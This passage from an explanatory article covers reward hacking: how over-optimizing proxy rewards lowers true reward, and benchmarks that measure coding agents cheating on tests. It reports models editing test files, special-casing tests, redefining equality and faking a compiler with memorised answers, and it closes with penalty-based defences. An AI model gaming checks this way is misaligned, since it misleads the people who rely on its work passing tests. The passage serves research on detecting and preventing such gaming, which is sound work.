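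Pan and colleagues also varied other kinds of optimizer strength. When they let the traffic agent control acceleration more precisely, its flawed reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. Giving the COVID agent more test results had a similar but smaller effect. In Riverraid, longer training under a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement raised the true reward, then lowered it. That flawed reward was not one of the five they classed as harmful, so training length and network size may not have the same effect.

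Stronger optimizers did better under another Riverraid reward, which encouraged the plane to survive while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of selection more precisely, using reward models, which are networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the team used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on most of its 100,000 comparisons, then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

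In their simplest method, the language model wrote n answers and the proxy picked the best one. The gold score first rose and then fell as n increased. The researchers fitted

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in gold score, α and β depend on the proxy, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model. Precisely, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for the best of n answers is ln n − (n − 1)/n. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

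The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. By this formula, if the gain peaked at 100 answers, it would disappear at about 5 million. So moderate over-optimization in this setting wastes effort long before it makes the answers worse than the original model's.

In the normal selection model, the permitted value always rises with the score, so it can't peak. Gao and colleagues infer that either the proxy's errors were not the kind this model assumes or another effect also contributed. The example with rare posts does produce a peak.

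In a comparison of language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger model did not over-optimize more. Both models reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. Proxies that were larger or had more training data gave better gold scores.

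### Newer results on selection and data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per question. They wanted to know how much selection a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, the gain can't exceed

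σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If K is the smaller of the two terms, harder selection can raise the true reward. Once K exceeds the other term, only more data can raise the limit.

Gains from more data grow very slowly. Raising M from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, increases √ln M by only 40%. The highest gold scores in the experiments followed this pattern closely for all three proxy sizes. For the smallest proxy, though, ln M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. A gold model judged these gains, and the researchers have yet to test the result with human preferences.

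### Do more capable models cheat more?

Results from recent studies of coding agents conflict. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in programming tasks to contradict the instructions. For example, a function should return 2, but the test passes only if it returns 3. An agent can pass such a test only by violating the instructions, so every pass counts as cheating.

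More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best model in the study at ordinary tasks, cheated on 76% of one set of tasks and 54% of another. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They gave agents 30 tasks, from building a small file parser to building a whole operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones.

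Every *SpecBench* task has an honest solution, and a stronger model can use its ability to find it. No honest solution passes the altered tests in *ImpossibleBench*, so greater ability can raise the score only through cheating. In terms of the selection model, greater ability increases the permitted value only in *SpecBench*, because *ImpossibleBench* has no permitted value.

*SpecBench* also counts any gap between scores on visible and hidden tests as reward hacking. Some weak models may have tried to write working software and failed, in which case the trend partly reflects competence. *SpecBench* did find deliberate exploits, though, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests.

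The gap was larger on bigger projects. For the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in code, though project size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five models tested also cheated more as the text-based games got harder. A more capable model may therefore cheat less on a given task, but people will give it harder tasks.

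The trend over time is also unclear. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant overall change in reward hacking between older and newer models on a fixed set of programming problems. Reward hacking declined among Anthropic's reasoning models, but GPT-5 and o4-mini had higher rates on ambiguous problems.

Very weak models may be unable to exploit a flaw. In a training environment from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a hacking rate of 8%, while several models with 7 to 8 billion had rates of 45% to 50%. The larger models were also much better at predicting what the evaluator would accept.

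Above that threshold, a larger model may hack less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reward hacking declined as models grew, but did not disappear. The lowest rate, 11.9%, came from combining the largest model (32 billion parameters) with an improved reward and clean data.

*ImpossibleBench* also tested the effect of blocking one way of cheating. Making the test files read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing them. It did not stop agents from writing code that recognised a particular test, or from redefining what "equal" meant so that every comparison succeeded. OpenAI's models already used a mix of these methods, so the effect of the block depended partly on how many other ways of cheating a model used.

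### Training for longer

*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes models trained on number puzzles with a reward they could cheat. Most standard models showed little tendency to do so. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers then showed the models about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2%, or fewer than 200, contained cheating. All the models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but most learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps, and two reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training.

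Llama 3.1 8B was given the same examples and hardly ever cheated, no matter how long it was trained. Longer training can make an occasional behaviour much more common, but it does not always.

Training can also reduce a model's real performance while its reward stays high. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which an agent used search to answer questions and earned separate points for searching, giving citations and using the right format. The share of held-out questions it answered exactly right fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while its training score stayed around 0.50. Letting it write longer answers did not help, because it could still earn the separate points without answering correctly.

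More reasoning may speed up reward exploitation. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) used a deliberately exploitable reward. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering exploited it sooner than models that did not, but both eventually exploited it almost as much as possible. A short experiment would have shown a large difference between them that later mostly disappeared.

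Zhao and colleagues also gave models more attempts without training them further. The average gap between the models' scores on visible and hidden tests persisted as they revised their programs, and in several cases it grew. More attempts gave the models more chances both to fix a program and to find one that passed the visible tests without being correct.

### When greater strength creates no pull to leak

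Stronger optimization doesn't favor routes that have no effect on the score. An exactly calculated path-specific objective removes the leaked value from the score. In the selection model, the recommender then chooses by permitted value alone, and the winning post's average leaked value is zero whether the recommender compares 10 posts or 10 million.

Side effects, however, can grow with harder selection even when the recommender gains nothing from them. Suppose posts with better content also tend to change moods more, with a correlation of 0.3. If the recommender chooses by permitted value alone, the average leaked value is 0.23 when it chooses from 10 posts and 0.49 when it chooses from 1,000.

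The calculation may also be slightly wrong. Suppose the company subtracts only 90% of the leaked value from the score. The winner's leaked value is still only 0.04 with 10 posts and 0.08 with 1,000. If the recommender starts writing its own posts and the variance of the leaked value rises to 1, the winner's leaked value rises to 0.32. An imperfect block can still be very useful, but a company would need to measure it again after giving the recommender new abilities.

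This kind of block avoids much of the nearest unblocked strategy problem. A penalty on heroin leaves pleasure in the score, so other drugs remain attractive. An objective that ignored every effect through brain chemistry would remove the benefit of all those drugs at once. Yudkowsky's argument would still apply to any paths the designer had left out. Similarly, blocking every artificial cue left Alavi's cat and dog classifier with none to use.

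Capable models may also understand and follow the intended rule. On one set of impossible tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The same wording reduced cheating less for another OpenAI model, o3, which still cheated 33% of the time. On the harder set, giving GPT-5 a way to report the problem and quit lowered its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. That option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

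GPT-5 did not need a separate patch for each way of cheating, which gives some support to Armstrong's hope. But a model that understands a rule may still break it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, telling models to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not end it.

### Limiting the optimizer

If the danger comes from optimizing an imperfect score too hard, the designer can optimize it less. In the example with rare posts, comparing 100 posts gives more than twice as much permitted value as comparing 1,000. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier proposals to limit optimization power. But it is hard to know where to stop when the designer can't measure the permitted value.

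A common method is to penalise the KL divergence from the original model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

A KL penalty can also fail when errors have heavy tails, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains. If a recommender always shows a kind of post that used to appear once in 500 times, its KL divergence is ln 500, or 6.2. If the post used to appear once in a million times, the divergence is only 13.8. But with the variance still at 0.25, the leaked value of the rarer post could be as large as 500, compared with 11.2 for the more common one. The penalty roughly doubles, while the benefit from leakage becomes 45 times as large. A bounded reward would prevent this.

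In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a penalty that grows faster. They start with a reference policy the designer considers acceptable, and assume that under this policy the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of r. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy until the true reward is lower than under the reference policy.

The reasoning behind their guarantee is short. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By a standard inequality, a new policy can raise the average error by at most √χ², where χ² is a measure of how far it has moved from the reference. Therefore

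r × true gain ≥ proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ².

An agent that maximises the right-hand side can't end up with a lower true reward than the reference policy, because staying with the reference scores zero. The weight √(1 − r²) matches the one that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives in the proxy's original units. The penalty for departing from the reference grows as the proxy becomes less reliable.

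To calculate χ², square how often the new policy takes each action in each situation, divide by how often the reference does so, add up the results and subtract 1. For a recommender that always shows posts the reference shows once in 500 times, χ² is 499. In the rare-post example, r² is 0.8 if the true reward is the permitted value:

| New policy | Proxy gain | Penalty | Lower bound on r × true gain |
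|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the rare posts | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Show only the half of posts with the best content | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The penalty cancels the whole benefit of the rare posts, so the recommender prefers better content. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in several environments, including tasks from Pan and colleagues' work. In every environment, policies trained with it earned a higher true reward than the alternatives. The usual approach compares only the actions two policies choose, not how often each policy reaches the situations in which it acts. In some environments, the researchers found it hard to tune that approach to prevent hacking and still allow much improvement.

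The guarantee covers the true reward as a whole. It doesn't ensure that any particular variable stays unchanged, and it can't fix a reference policy that already manipulates people. The method also discourages good actions that the reference policy rarely takes and forbids those it never takes, so it loses some of the benefit of a stronger optimizer.

The designer also has to know r, which requires measuring the true reward under the reference policy. That is hard for a delicate state such as a person's opinions. If the designer overestimated r² as 0.95, the penalty for always showing the rare posts would be about 5 instead of 10, and the recommender would choose them. A designer who estimated r from 200 posts would probably see none of the rare ones, find a perfect correlation and set the penalty to zero.
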